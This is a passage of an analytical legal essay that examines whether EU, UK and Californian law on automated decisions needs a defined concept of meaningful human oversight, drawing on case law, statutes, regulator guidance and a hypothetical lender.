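# Does AI regulation need a legal concept of meaningful human oversight?

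## What the law asks of the human beside the machine

Human oversight is an arrangement in which people monitor an artificial intelligence (AI) system and can intervene to prevent or correct harm. Lawmakers turn to it when software makes or shapes decisions about loans, jobs, welfare benefits, online speech or the use of force. In the European Union (EU), the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, and the AI Act of 2024 all give a person a role in the process, but the person's duties and the term for them vary by law.

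Critics worry about rubber-stamping, where a person formally approves a machine's output without really considering it. The company can then say that a human was involved, but the applicant or patient has gained very little. Critics therefore call for *meaningful* human oversight, which achieves its purpose in practice. Regulators could make that phrase a dedicated legal concept with its own definition and test, much as data protection law defines "personal data". Or they could leave it as an ordinary phrase and rely on notions that courts already apply, such as control, review and judgment. The choice matters to companies, which must know what to build and whom to hire, and to courts, which must know when a company has failed.

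### Where the person stands

The usual term, "human in the loop", comes from engineering. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces it to three fields. In aviation it meant an operator who had to prevent unintended harm. In the debate on autonomous weapons it meant someone who authorises a consequential act, and in machine learning someone whose corrections help to train the model. Now that AI systems carry out multi-step tasks with some autonomy, a single user may have to fill all three roles. Academic disciplines still understand the phrase differently, though. Computer scientists mostly apply it to the training phase, as *Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025) found in a study of consumer lending, whereas regulators apply it to a system already in use. An engineer and a lawyer may therefore mean different employees when they agree that a product has a human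 in the loop.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes a human in the loop from a human on the loop by what happens if the person does nothing. If no decision is made, the person is in the loop. If the decision goes ahead but the person could have stopped or changed it, they are on the loop. The paper illustrates the difference with a well-known scale of automation levels. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, so an inattentive person blocks the decision. At level six, the human has a limited time to veto before the computer acts, so an inattentive person lets the decision through. The scale treats this reversal as one more small step towards automation.

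Whether a system has a human in the loop depends on which decision is meant, because the same person can be in the loop for one decision and on the loop for another. Baum and Laux describe a car that changes lanes only when the driver confirms, chooses its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency faster than any driver could react. The driver is in the loop for lane changes, on the loop for the route, and neither for emergency braking at that moment. The driver might still be able to set the brake's sensitivity beforehand, which Baum and Laux treat as a form of control exercised in advance.

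A person can also review a system's decisions after they take effect. Someone who reads the daily logs or runs a weekly audit can change how the system treats later cases, but the decisions already made stand. Someone who handles a complaint reopens one particular decision, and this is usually what lawyers mean by human review. Whether a decision has taken effect matters more than how much time has passed. If a company holds back a batch of decisions until an employee has looked at them, that employee is still reviewing them before they take effect.

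A hypothetical lender uses an AI system to score 1,000 credit applications a day, and two employees must approve every result before it takes effect. If they split the applications and each work eight hours without a break, they have less than 58 seconds for each one. They are in the loop because nothing happens without them, and Baum and Laux count a compulsory sign-off as a gate "however routine". But their place in the process doesn't settle whether their job is to decide, check, listen or take the blame.

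### Four kinds of rule

EU law has no single rule about people who work alongside machines. *A Warm Body in the Loop* (Schwemer and Koivisto, 2025) sorts the existing rules into four kinds.

In their scheme, human oversight means that people must be able to supervise an AI system. This requirement is mainly in Article 14 of the AI Act, which covers systems the Act classes as high-risk. Human intervention is a backup for decisions that a machine makes alone. It falls under Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts such decisions when they have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. Where an exception allows such a decision, the affected person can still ask for a human to step in.

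Human review comes from the regulation of online platforms. Article 20 of the Digital Services Act and Article 17 of the 2019 Copyright Directive let a platform remove a post or a video automatically, but if the user complains, a person must review the decision. The Digital Services Act's term for these reviewers is "appropriately qualified staff". Schwemer and Koivisto doubt that this is always enough, since the removal may have done its harm before anyone reviews it.

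The remaining kind of rule limits automation. Some tasks must stay with people, and Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits certain uses of AI altogether. Schwemer and Koivisto note that if a law requires a person at the complaint stage, it implies that everything before the complaint may run without one. Requiring a human at one stage can therefore permit automation at the others.

The four kinds do not neatly match the places around the loop. Review comes after the event by definition, and oversight in the AI Act's sense mostly suits a person on the loop. Intervention is harder to place because under the GDPR it usually means a person re-examining a finished decision, which is close to what platform law calls review, while the word itself suggests interrupting a running process.

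### A missing vocabulary and a missing reason

Schwemer and Koivisto's complaint has two parts, and they deserve separate treatment because the evidence for them differs.

The rules grew up in separate laws, and nobody has given them a common set of terms. For example, the new Consumer Credit Directive gives borrowers a right to "human intervention" when a lender uses automated processing to assess them. Its rules apply from 20 November 2026, according to *Distance Marketing of Financial Services Directive (EU) 2023/2673*, a page from Malta's consumer authority, MCCAA. In the text that the Council of the EU published, Article 18(8) divides this right into three parts: a clear explanation of the assessment, a chance for the borrower to put their own view, and a review of the assessment and the decision. Review is therefore part of intervention here, although Schwemer and Koivisto list it as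 a separate kind of rule. The next paragraph of the article requires lenders to inform rejected applicants of their right to "human assessment", a term it leaves undefined. The drafters presumably meant the same right, but a borrower's lawyer could argue otherwise.

The Platform Work Directive, which protects people who find work through apps, combines three of the four kinds of rule in two articles. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2831* (2024). In the official text on EUR-Lex, Article 10, headed "Human oversight", requires platforms to evaluate how automated decisions affect the people who work for them. They must do this at least every two years and involve workers' representatives. The staff responsible need competence, training and the authority to override decisions, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline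 them for doing this work. Article 10 also says that only "a human being" may suspend or close a worker's account or take an equally damaging step. Article 11, headed "Human review", entitles workers to an explanation, a contact person to discuss it with, and a written answer within two weeks if they ask the platform to review a decision.

This can count for the complaint or against it. Oversight here is largely a periodic study of effects, whereas the AI Act describes a person who watches a system and can stop it, so the same label now covers two jobs. Article 11 has "human" in its heading, but the word does not appear in the provisions under it. They require the platform to conduct the review without specifying who, or what, does the reviewing. Against the complaint, the drafters kept oversight, decision and review separate within one statute, with different duties for each, without needing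 a general concept.

The other part of the complaint is that the rules do not explain why the human is needed. Schwemer and Koivisto ask whether human intervention makes a decision legitimate simply because someone is there to answer for the result, or whether presence without any power to correct things is only symbolic. They suspect that lawmakers have been relying on an unexamined trust in people, whose flaws at least feel familiar. Such trust can protect a bad practice because humans carry it out, and it can keep out a well-designed system that would do better. Judging whether a person improves decisions would require a benchmark, and they point out that nobody has settled whether it should be the error rate or something else. Melanie Fink, who studies how public authorities use AI, has similar doubts. According to Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026), she sees putting a human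 in the loop as a starting point more than a solution.

This goes slightly too far as a description of EU law, because the AI Act does give a reason for human oversight. Article 14(2), reprinted in *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025), gives oversight the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. But that aim is broad enough to fit almost any provision of the Act, and it gives an individual overseer little guidance on what to look for. The complaint still holds in a weaker form, because where EU law states a purpose, it states it for the system as a whole and seldom for the individual.

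Schwemer and Koivisto propose a modest remedy. The EU is revising its digital legislation in a series of simplification packages, and they suggest that it "may be worthwhile" to use the occasion to explore consolidating the provisions of the AI Act, the Digital Services Act and the GDPR. This would produce clearer definitions of oversight, intervention and review, which laws for particular sectors could then apply. They stress that lawmakers could do this without first settling whether, when, where and how humans should stay involved. That makes the proposal politically easier, but it also weakens it. Lawmakers can define review as a second look by a person without knowing its purpose, but they need some idea of that purpose to decide how thorough the look must be or what the reviewer must know. Schwemer and Koivisto partly concede this. They allow that the trouble may lie deeper than untidy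 drafting, in modern law's difficulty in regulating anything non-human except through a human intermediary, and they accept that systematisation alone cannot resolve that.

### Three questions to keep apart

People arguing about meaningful human oversight tend to conflate whether existing law has a gap, whether a rule must state its purpose to work, and whether one concept would serve all the rules.

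A legal gap exists if someone suffers a wrong that no current rule covers, or if courts have no workable way to apply a rule that does. Confusing vocabulary does not prove either. A borrower whom a lender rejects already has the three rights in Article 18(8), and the first paragraph of that article requires the lender to carry out a "thorough assessment" in the consumer's interest, whether people or software do the work. A sceptic about new concepts would say that this ordinary duty already catches a lender whose staff approve refusals unread. But software might be thorough on its own, and the lender would then meet the duty even though the human contributed nothing. Whether that is a gap depends on whether the law was meant to require something of the human in the first place. Koivisto, Koulu and Larsson (2024), in *User accounts*, argue that technological concepts have entered legal language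 as transplants, even irritants, and remain cut off from the established vocabulary of public law. If they are right, some of the apparent gap may come from the new words, and lawyers might close it by going back to the old ones.

The question of purpose is separate, because many rules work without stating their reasons. If no person took part, a platform has clearly broken a ban on closing workers' accounts by algorithm alone. The ban is harder to apply when a manager clicks "confirm" on a list of forty accounts. Knowing why the drafters wanted a human involved would help a judge decide whether the manager took those decisions, and without that the judge has only the ordinary meaning of the words. Stating the purpose does not settle every case, however. Baum and Laux define an overseer as someone prepared and placed to reduce the risks of AI "substantially", but acknowledge that it is hard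 to say what is sufficient without an agreed measure of "safe enough".

The causal test gives some reason to doubt the case for a single concept. Baum and Laux argue that an overseer, in that role, stands outside the decision and corrects it, while a human in the loop helps produce it. One person can do both, but they warn that someone who runs a process is a compromised judge of it. A definition broad enough for both roles risks losing what is distinctive about each. Züger and colleagues propose one about as broad for the human in the loop, covering anyone who significantly affects the quality of decisions at any stage in a system's life, and they accept that what counts as significant will depend on the case. A narrower definition would be easier for courts to apply but would leave people out. Griesel and Matschak (2025), in *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal*,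 found that no uniform standard had yet emerged even for oversight alone.

These questions can be answered separately. A lawyer could find a serious gap in the rules on credit scoring and want to fill it with a duty that applies only to lenders. Another could find no gap but still want common definitions so that a company subject to four statutes can use one handbook. Schwemer and Koivisto ask for clearer definitions of oversight, intervention and review, which is different from asking for a single concept of meaningful human oversight.

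## What human oversight is supposed to achieve

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), an article on American law, lists nine possible reasons for having a person work alongside an automated system. The person may correct the system, take over when it fails, give reasons for its decisions, protect the dignity of the people it affects, or bear responsibility for the result. The person may also slow the system down, keep a job that would otherwise be automated, help customers use the software, or serve as a token sign that somebody has done something about automation. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans now in the loop serve this last purpose.

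The roles of token, protected worker and customer helper do not bear on whether oversight is *meaningful*. A token only has to be present, and a rule that protects radiologists' jobs succeeds if they stay employed, even if they never improve a diagnosis. Helping customers use the software is mostly a matter of convenience. Six roles remain, but correction includes both catching mistakes and adapting a sound general rule to an unusual person. These need different powers, so counting them separately gives seven purposes.

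Other lists are shorter. According to Leiden University, Melanie Fink divides the human's roles into those oriented towards output, process and accountability. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) connects oversight with fairness in three ways: it may reduce discrimination, provide someone to hold accountable, and bring empathy into a decision. *Humanwashing* (2026) finds that three problems Eggert raised about lethal AI systems (compliance, dignity and responsibility) also arise in healthcare and finance. Every list includes responsibility in some form, but only the longest has separate entries for a system's failure and its speed.

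### Better decisions

Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to accuse benefit claimants of fraud and take money from their wages and tax refunds, without any human involvement. Crootof and colleagues report that a later audit found 93% of these accusations to be wrong, compared with 44% in cases that a human had reviewed. The gap suggests that reviewers helped, although the cases they saw may have differed from the rest. Even so, a 44% error rate is poor. After a class action, the state agreed to involve a human in every finding of fraud, but this did not guarantee a particular standard of accuracy.

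To correct errors, an overseer must do better than the machine in at least some cases, be able to tell which ones, and have the authority to change the result, ideally before it takes effect. Orrie Dinstein and Jaymin Kim, writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, say that oversight for accuracy requires someone who knows the subject matter, while oversight for transparency requires someone who understands how the system works. They also say that human involvement can make results worse. For example, continuous intervention in software that sharpens photographs by objective criteria will probably add errors. Fink is generally doubtful about using human oversight to correct errors, because she thinks people are not very good at double-checking the accuracy of an algorithm's output.

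Bias needs a different kind of checking. Corrêa and colleagues want overseers to know the people and places a company applies its system to, since the developer may have designed the safeguards without that knowledge. But an employee who reads one file at a time cannot see that the system refuses women more often than men with the same income. Finding and correcting that pattern requires an overseer who can analyse hundreds of past decisions statistically and get the system changed.

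Human oversight can adapt a decision to an individual when a system's output may be sound for most people but doesn't suit that person. Crootof and colleagues imagine software that estimates the risk of a medical treatment on the assumption that blood transfusions are available. That estimate is wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses them, and a doctor who knows the patient can adjust it. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) argues more generally that every rule developers derive from data leaves some people as exceptions through no fault of their own, and that a small change to the data or the objective may produce a different set of exceptions. A rule's good average record is therefore weak evidence that it suits a particular person.

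This overseer needs discretion to depart from the rule and time to find out about the person. Corrêa and colleagues call the relevant ability empathy, and give the example of a teacher who learns that a failing student is looking after siblings at home. But discretion also weakens consistency. A manager who extends a deadline for an employee who is visibly grieving may not do so for one who grieves privately. Corrêa and colleagues hope oversight will provide both empathy and non-discrimination, but a company that gives its staff more room for empathy will have to watch more carefully for discrimination.

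### The person on the receiving end

Someone who has lost a job or been denied parole usually wants to know why, and often wants to respond. Reasons help them decide whether to accept the decision or fight it. Crootof and colleagues observe that a human who only explains a machine's decision needs to understand its grounds but doesn't need the power to change it. Someone who hears objections needs that power too, because there is little point in persuading a person who cannot change the decision. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, in addition to rules for the system as a whole.

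Fink thinks that people are better suited to this task than to checking accuracy, because they can provide the "ear" to which affected individuals are entitled. The two tasks also happen at different times. An error-checker should ideally finish before the borrower learns of a refusal, but a hearing can begin only once the borrower knows what the lender has decided or plans to decide.

A language model can now read a borrower's letter and reply to every point in it. Since software can take in new facts, the argument for having a person hear the borrower must be either that people weigh those facts better or that the borrower's dignity calls for a human answer.

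Crootof and colleagues distinguish two versions of the claim that human oversight protects dignity. In the strong version, a decision is less objectifying simply because a human makes it. In the weaker version, the human helps by doing something else, such as considering context or allowing the person affected to object. If the weaker version is right, dignity is not really a separate purpose of oversight, and a law that secures a fair hearing has already secured most of it. The strong version makes dignity a separate purpose, but it also makes failure hard to recognise, because a bored official meets its requirement as fully as an attentive one.

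How much dignity matters varies with the decision. Dignity is no reason to require a human to decide whether an air defence system should shoot down an incoming missile. At the other extreme, Crootof and colleagues suggest that judges should perhaps keep a central role in sentencing even if an algorithm could predict reoffending more accurately. A law on sentencing might knowingly accept more errors for the sake of dignity, so accuracy alone would be the wrong measure of the judge's role.

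Public opinion offers some support for having a human present. In a study cited by Crootof and colleagues, Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman found that people saw a legal decision as less legitimate the more AI was involved in it. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* reports strong evidence that adding a human makes people more willing to adopt AI, but only limited evidence that the human reduces the risks. A powerless employee could reassure people as much as a powerful one, so reassurance is a poor measure of whether oversight works and may even lead people to accept a system they should resist.

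### Responsibility, failure and speed

Software cannot compensate a victim, and the threat of having to pay does not deter it. Corrêa and colleagues treat this as a reason to assign oversight to people or organisations that the law can hold liable. Such an overseer must have real influence over the outcome, which for Crootof and colleagues means power, information, judgement and time. Without these, the law may blame someone who could not have prevented the harm. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) likewise warns that adding a human should not be a way to deflect accountability for a system's decisions.

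Keeping a system safe when it fails takes yet another kind of person. A pilot who must take over when the autopilot sends the plane into a dive needs training, practice and controls that work at short notice, but doesn't need to approve each small correction on an ordinary flight. Months may pass without any intervention, which is not evidence that the oversight is either good or bad.

The overseer's job is easiest when its purpose is to slow a system down. Crootof and colleagues note that regulators could curb the risks of high-frequency trading by requiring a human to approve each trade. The delay itself reduces the risk, so the person approving the trades need not understand them. A similar delay would be dangerous in a car's emergency braking system.

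The seven purposes make different demands:

| Purpose | Who the overseer must be | When they act | Power and knowledge they need | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting errors | Someone who beats the machine on identifiable cases; for bias, someone who can read statistics | Before the decision takes effect; for bias, after many decisions | The underlying facts and authority to change the result or the system | Errors pass, or the overseer spoils correct results |
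| Fitting the individual case | Someone who knows the person's circumstances or can find out | Before the decision, or on review | Discretion to depart from the rule | An unusual person gets the standard answer |
| Giving a hearing | Someone open to persuasion | Once the person knows the actual or proposed decision | The reasons for the decision and authority to reopen it | Nothing the person says could change anything |
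| Respecting dignity | Disputed: any human, or only an attentive one | During the decision or the encounter | Time and attention | The person meets indifference or humiliation |
| Locating responsibility | Someone with a real say in the outcome | Before the decision takes effect | Authority, information and time | Blame falls on someone who could not have acted differently |
| Keeping a failing system safe | A trained operator | At short notice, perhaps very rarely | A way to stop or replace the system | The operator steps in too late or makes things worse |
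| Slowing the system | Almost anyone | Before each decision | Power to withhold approval | Decisions still go out at machine speed |

### The lender's two employees

The hypothetical lender's two employees have less than a minute to approve each credit decision. If the purpose of oversight is to slow the system down, this works well, even if the employees never read a file. A software fault cannot issue 50,000 bad loans overnight, because an employee has to click to approve each one.

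Whether the review corrects an error depends on the type of error. An employee can notice in a minute that an applicant's income is missing a zero, but reassessing the applicant's ability to repay takes longer, and anyone who tries will fall behind. The applicant gets no hearing, because the employees finish their review before the applicant knows about the refusal.

Suppose the lender tries to fix this by moving one employee to the phones to hear complaints from rejected applicants, with authority to reverse refusals. This helps those applicants, but the remaining employee must now approve all 1,000 of the day's decisions alone, in under 29 seconds each, and will catch fewer errors. The people who lose out include borrowers whom the software wrongly approved for loans they cannot afford, and who have no reason to call.

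The lender could instead tell both employees to use their discretion in hard cases. Some unusual applicants would then get a decision that suits them. Others with the same finances might get a different answer because the other employee handled their file, and a check for discrimination should catch that kind of unequal treatment. A larger staff would ease the conflict over employees' time but, if anything, make consistency harder, because more people would be using their discretion.

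To judge whether the lender's oversight was good enough, a court needs to know what the employees were there to do. It matters that they were in the loop and that they had less than a minute, but how much each fact matters depends on that purpose.

### Does any purpose need a human?

Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, tests the assumption that a human is a sensible means to each of these ends. For state decisions such as bail and welfare, he finds no purpose that justifies a general right to a human decider. People already choose the data and variables for every tool used in these decisions, so Huq argues that the right is meaningful only if it requires human judgement after the tool has classified a particular person.

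On accuracy, Huq argues that machine-learning tools often make fewer errors than people at tasks both can do, and that human review may add new errors. In 2005 the US Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines, in effect a very simple algorithm, advisory instead of binding. Differences between judges then grew sharply, almost doubling in some places. This evidence is only suggestive, since judges can differ without being wrong, and Huq accepts that disparity alone does not prove a system is flawed.

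The hardest case for Huq is Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost out on housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. One conscientious official investigated and found the mistake, which seems an obvious reason to give everyone in Taylor's position access to such an official. Huq replies that a right of appeal would also attract people whom the system had rightly refused, called "Elizabeth Taylors" in the article. Wealth and education may be better predictors of who appeals than the merits of the case, and the official has no easy way to tell the two groups apart. In an essay for Psyche, Huq imagines wealthy parents who successfully contest their children's deservedly low grades, which increases the total number of errors.

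Huq also objects to a hearing because, where the law bases a decision on a fixed set of facts, any other fact is irrelevant whoever hears it. If a tool leaves out something important, Huq argues, the agency should fix it for everyone, not only for those who complain. A hearing may not protect dignity either, since an official who sizes up a welfare applicant in two minutes may humiliate them more than a machine would. Huq instead proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision," which at a minimum is free of flawed training data and meets common industry standards.

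The argument about who appeals is a strong reason not to rely on complaints to find errors, but a weaker reason to reject hearings themselves. Huq judges hearings largely by their effect on the total number of errors, and suspects that any remaining wish for a human is "little more than an aesthetic preference". The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* goes further, suggesting that the public may in time call for AI to make governmental decisions. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) object that arguments from human failings overlook the special emotional and moral considerations in decisions about people. The disagreement is about whether the state owes someone like Taylor a good system or an answer in her own case. The state could meet the first obligation and still get her case wrong, which would be regrettable but tolerable, much as criminal courts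 accept that some convictions will be mistaken. It could not meet the second just by lowering its error rate.

Huq also leaves people a larger role than the article's conclusion suggests. Huq excludes machines from decisions with an ethical component, which covers many of the questions courts now resolve, and accepts human audits of whole systems. The exclusion rests partly on a 2020 forecast of what machines would be able to do. A lawmaker who wants people to make ethical decisions however capable machines become will need a different reason, most obviously dignity or responsibility.

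If even part of this is right, human oversight is one means among several. Better data may correct more errors than a reviewer, and a cap on transactions per minute can slow a system without human approval. A law that requires a human for either purpose should explain why the alternatives would not be enough.

### The argument from purpose

Crootof and colleagues maintain that nobody can assess whether a human improves a system without knowing what the human is supposed to do. Applied to a legal test of meaningful human oversight, the argument runs as follows:

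1. Oversight is meaningful only if it is adequate to some end.
2. The ends of oversight differ, and an arrangement that is adequate to one can be inadequate to another.
3. Therefore nobody can test whether oversight is meaningful until someone has named the end.

A court would have to decide which kinds of difference count even if it accepted a critic's objection to the first premise. The critic could say that "meaningful" only means "more than nominal", so the court would ask whether the human made any difference. The answer would depend on the kind of difference, since the lender's employees greatly affect how fast it lends but have almost no effect on who gets a loan.

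The lender's choices support the second premise, but there are still two ways around the conclusion. One is to require only what all the ends have in common, which is very little. Slowing a system takes no expertise, and a pilot on standby may never take part in an individual decision, so the common minimum is close to a person who is present and can withhold consent or press stop, and someone who rubber-stamps every decision would meet it. The other way is to require adequacy for every end at once. This would be very expensive, and it isn't always possible, because discretion conflicts with consistency and an emergency brake cannot wait for approval.

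The more serious objection is that legal concepts can work well even when they serve mixed purposes. Negligence law requires reasonable care from drivers, surgeons and schools. Lawyers still disagree about whether its purpose is to compensate victims, deter carelessness or put right a wrong between two people, but courts decide cases without settling the question. Huq contrasts a speed limit of 50 miles an hour with a command to "drive reasonably", which lets a court consider factors that the legislature did not foresee. "Meaningful oversight" could be a standard like "drive reasonably", and judges could work out what it requires case by case.

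Reasonable care has several justifications, but its aim is fairly stable. Whatever negligence law is ultimately for, the judge in a road accident case knows that the driver was supposed to avoid injuring people, and can compare the driver with a reasonable one. In the lender's case, the judge does not yet know whether the employees were supposed to prevent wrong refusals, listen to applicants or slow down the software. The judge cannot compare them with a reasonable overseer, because a reasonable person would behave differently in each of these jobs.

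This answers the objection, but it also means the argument does not show that a general concept of meaningful oversight is impossible. A statute could define meaningful oversight as oversight adequate to the purpose for which the law requires it, and a court could look for that purpose in the provision at hand, as courts often do when a text is unclear. Such a definition would be coherent, but what it required would depend mostly on the provision that supplied the purpose. Crootof and colleagues would prefer lawmakers to state the human's role outright, but they accept that others can sometimes infer it.

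They also offer a fallback for regulators who do not want to choose. The law could require those who design or use a system to declare what purpose its human overseers serve. Those who defended their answer well would face lighter scrutiny, while those who refused to answer would be fined or presumed to be acting in bad faith. This would at least give a court something to test, but it would also give companies a reason to choose an undemanding purpose. The lender could truthfully declare that its two employees are there to slow the software down, and it would pass the test even if they never read an application.

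## Human involvement as a threshold in data protection law

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts certain decisions that a machine takes alone. Human involvement works as a threshold, because the restrictions do not apply if a person takes a real part in the decision. Article 22 does not require companies to involve a human in every decision, but whether its restrictions apply depends on how much involvement is enough. The GDPR leaves that question to regulators and courts, while the UK has written a dedicated term into statute and California has put a definition in its regulations.

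### How the test works

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, breaks the test into steps in its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The EU test has the same structure.

A company first asks whether its system makes a decision about a person, and can stop there if it does not. The ICO reads "decision" broadly but excludes software that merely applies a rule a human has set, such as a checkout that refuses certain payment cards. A lettings platform that weighs someone's payment history and past ratings before letting them rent makes a decision, because the outcome depends on an evaluation of that person.

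If there is a decision, the company asks whether it is significant. A decision is significant if it has a legal effect, as a visa refusal does, or a similarly serious effect, as the refusal of an online credit application does. A film recommendation normally has neither. The same kind of decision can be significant for some customers but not others, and the ICO advises companies that cannot confidently tell these customers apart to apply the safeguards to everyone.

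The remaining question is whether a human was meaningfully involved in the decision. If so, only the general duties of data protection law apply, such as fairness and accuracy. Otherwise, the decision is solely automated, and the consequences depend on the country. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, a company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if the law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. A company that relies on a contract or consent must also let the person express a view, contest the decision and obtain human intervention.

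The UK had the same rule until 5 February 2026. It now allows most solely automated decisions, provided the company tells people about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records.

### When the score is the decision

A bank can have an employee issue a loan decision even when an automated score determines the outcome. The EU Court of Justice dealt with this problem in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, 2023). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. An applicant who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at the score. SCHUFA described its method only in general terms and treated the details as a trade secret. It also argued that the lenders made the decisions.

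The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to start, carry out or end a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. On SCHUFA's reading, SCHUFA would have owed the applicant no explanation because it had not decided anything, and the bank could not have given one because it did not know how the score worked. The Court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so people do not have to object before it protects them.

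After this judgment it is harder to escape Article 22 by adding a person downstream. If bank staff almost always follow the score, it still counts as the automated decision even though they sign the refusal. But the Court set no threshold below "almost all cases", and it is difficult to see how it could have, because the rate of agreement alone does not show how much staff rely on the score. Staff who depart from it one time in five might be relying on it heavily, or they might be reading every file carefully and usually agreeing because the score is accurate.

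### The Uber and Ola drivers

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered how much human involvement puts a decision outside Article 22. Drivers, most of them British, had brought cases against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola.

Uber closed some drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. Its software flagged unusual activity, and Uber told the court that specialist staff then investigated and that two of them had to agree before it closed an account. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court did not. Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge these employees had, or that anyone had spoken to the drivers first. The appeal court concluded that the human involvement was not much more than "a purely symbolic act", so Uber had to explain the logic behind the decisions.

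The court's other rulings dealt with processes in which nobody looked at the individual driver, such as Uber's allocation of rides and Ola's deductions from pay. It treated these processes as significant too, because they affected what drivers could earn.

Uber required two employees to agree before it closed an account, so people were plainly involved, but it lost because it could not prove that their involvement was more than token. The court reached that result without a statutory definition, relying on the word "solely" in Article 22 and on 2018 guidance from EU data protection authorities. The authorities had warned that a company cannot avoid the article by "fabricating human involvement", and that the person needs the authority and competence to change the decision. The case is good evidence that courts can catch token approval under existing law, but weaker evidence that they can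 do so reliably, since two courts disagreed about the same arrangement and a company with better records might have won.

### A dedicated term in UK law

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in the UK with Articles 22A to 22D. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of someone's characteristics or behaviour. This may have some of the same effect as *SCHUFA*, which was decided after Brexit and does not bind UK courts. With Parliament's approval, ministers can also make regulations specifying cases in which human involvement does or does not count as meaningful.

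The UK therefore has a dedicated legal term, but the articles do not explain what makes involvement meaningful. The ICO's draft guidance offers five criteria. The human should:

1. review the decision at a point where the review can really affect the outcome;
2. be able to influence the outcome;
3. have the discretion and authority to change the decision;
4. have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks; and
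5. take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The list is not exhaustive, and the ICO expects the person to apply it to every decision. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because the decisions that nobody checks have no human involvement. The person must act before the company applies the decision and while it is still possible to change it. Designing the system does not count, because that happens long before any decision about an individual. Entering the data does not count either. The ICO wants companies to keep a record of what the human did.

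In one of the ICO's examples, a manager reviews an employee's clocking-in data and then decides to issue a warning for lateness. The manager is meaningfully involved even though software flagged the employee. No person is meaningfully involved when a factory lets software set each worker's pay for every shift.

The criteria are more useful than the word "meaningful" alone, but most of them describe the employee's position. An employee can have authority, training and influence on paper and still approve every decision without reading it. Only the requirements to review the decision and to consider the data behind it concern what the employee does. The ICO sets no minimum review time and does not ask whether the review improves decisions, so an attentive reviewer who makes them worse would still meet the criteria. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output, could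 also weaken a review that meets all five criteria.

The rule on spot checks makes sense for sorting decisions, because a borrower gains little from an employee reading someone else's file. It would be a poor general rule for oversight, because finding discrimination requires auditing many decisions. The ICO does not discourage audits, but they do not count as human involvement under this test.

Parliament also uses the term to impose a duty after a decision, whereas the threshold test uses it to release an organisation from duties. The Data Protection Act 2018 contains parallel rules for law enforcement, which cover only decisions with adverse effects. Police may withhold the safeguards where necessary, for example to avoid prejudicing an investigation, but they must then reconsider the decision with meaningful human involvement as soon as reasonably practicable.

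The ordinary safeguard, by contrast, is a right to obtain "human intervention", without the word "meaningful". Read literally, the law sets a stricter standard for human involvement that removes the safeguards than for human intervention that serves as one. A court would probably expect the intervention to have some substance anyway, but a single defined concept would have avoided the question.

The ICO's criteria are not yet settled. According to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, the consultation ran until 29 May 2026, and the ICO's page still described the guidance as a draft in June. The final guidance will still be the regulator's interpretation, and a court could disagree with it.

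### California's definition

California's privacy regulator defines human involvement in its regulations. Its rules on automated decision-making technology, which businesses must follow from 1 January 2027, cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. A business substantially replaces human decision-making when it uses the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement. Human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret and use the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

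California requires less knowledge of the system than the ICO does, because the reviewer must understand the output but not necessarily the logic and risks behind it. However, it requires a broader review of the case. The ICO's reviewer considers the data and factors on which the decision was based, which might only mean rereading the software's inputs. California's reviewer must also consider other relevant information, which makes it harder to assume that those inputs included all the necessary facts.

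An earlier draft of California's rules also covered technology whose output was a key factor in a human's decision. The regulator dropped this, so even a very influential score falls outside the rules once a competent person with authority has analysed the case. In *SCHUFA*, by contrast, Article 22 applied because of heavy reliance on the score. California is clearer about what the human must do, but it gives less weight to the machine's influence on the result.

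Businesses that fall within the rules must tell people before using the technology, explain its use on request and often let them opt out. They can usually avoid offering an opt-out by letting people appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. A business can therefore involve a human before the decision to stay outside the rules, or offer a human appeal afterwards to reduce its obligations under them.

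### The lender under the five criteria

Suppose the hypothetical lender operates in the UK. Its two employees together approve 1,000 credit decisions a day and have less than 58 seconds for each one. Refusing credit is a significant decision, so the lender's duties depend on whether these employees are meaningfully involved.

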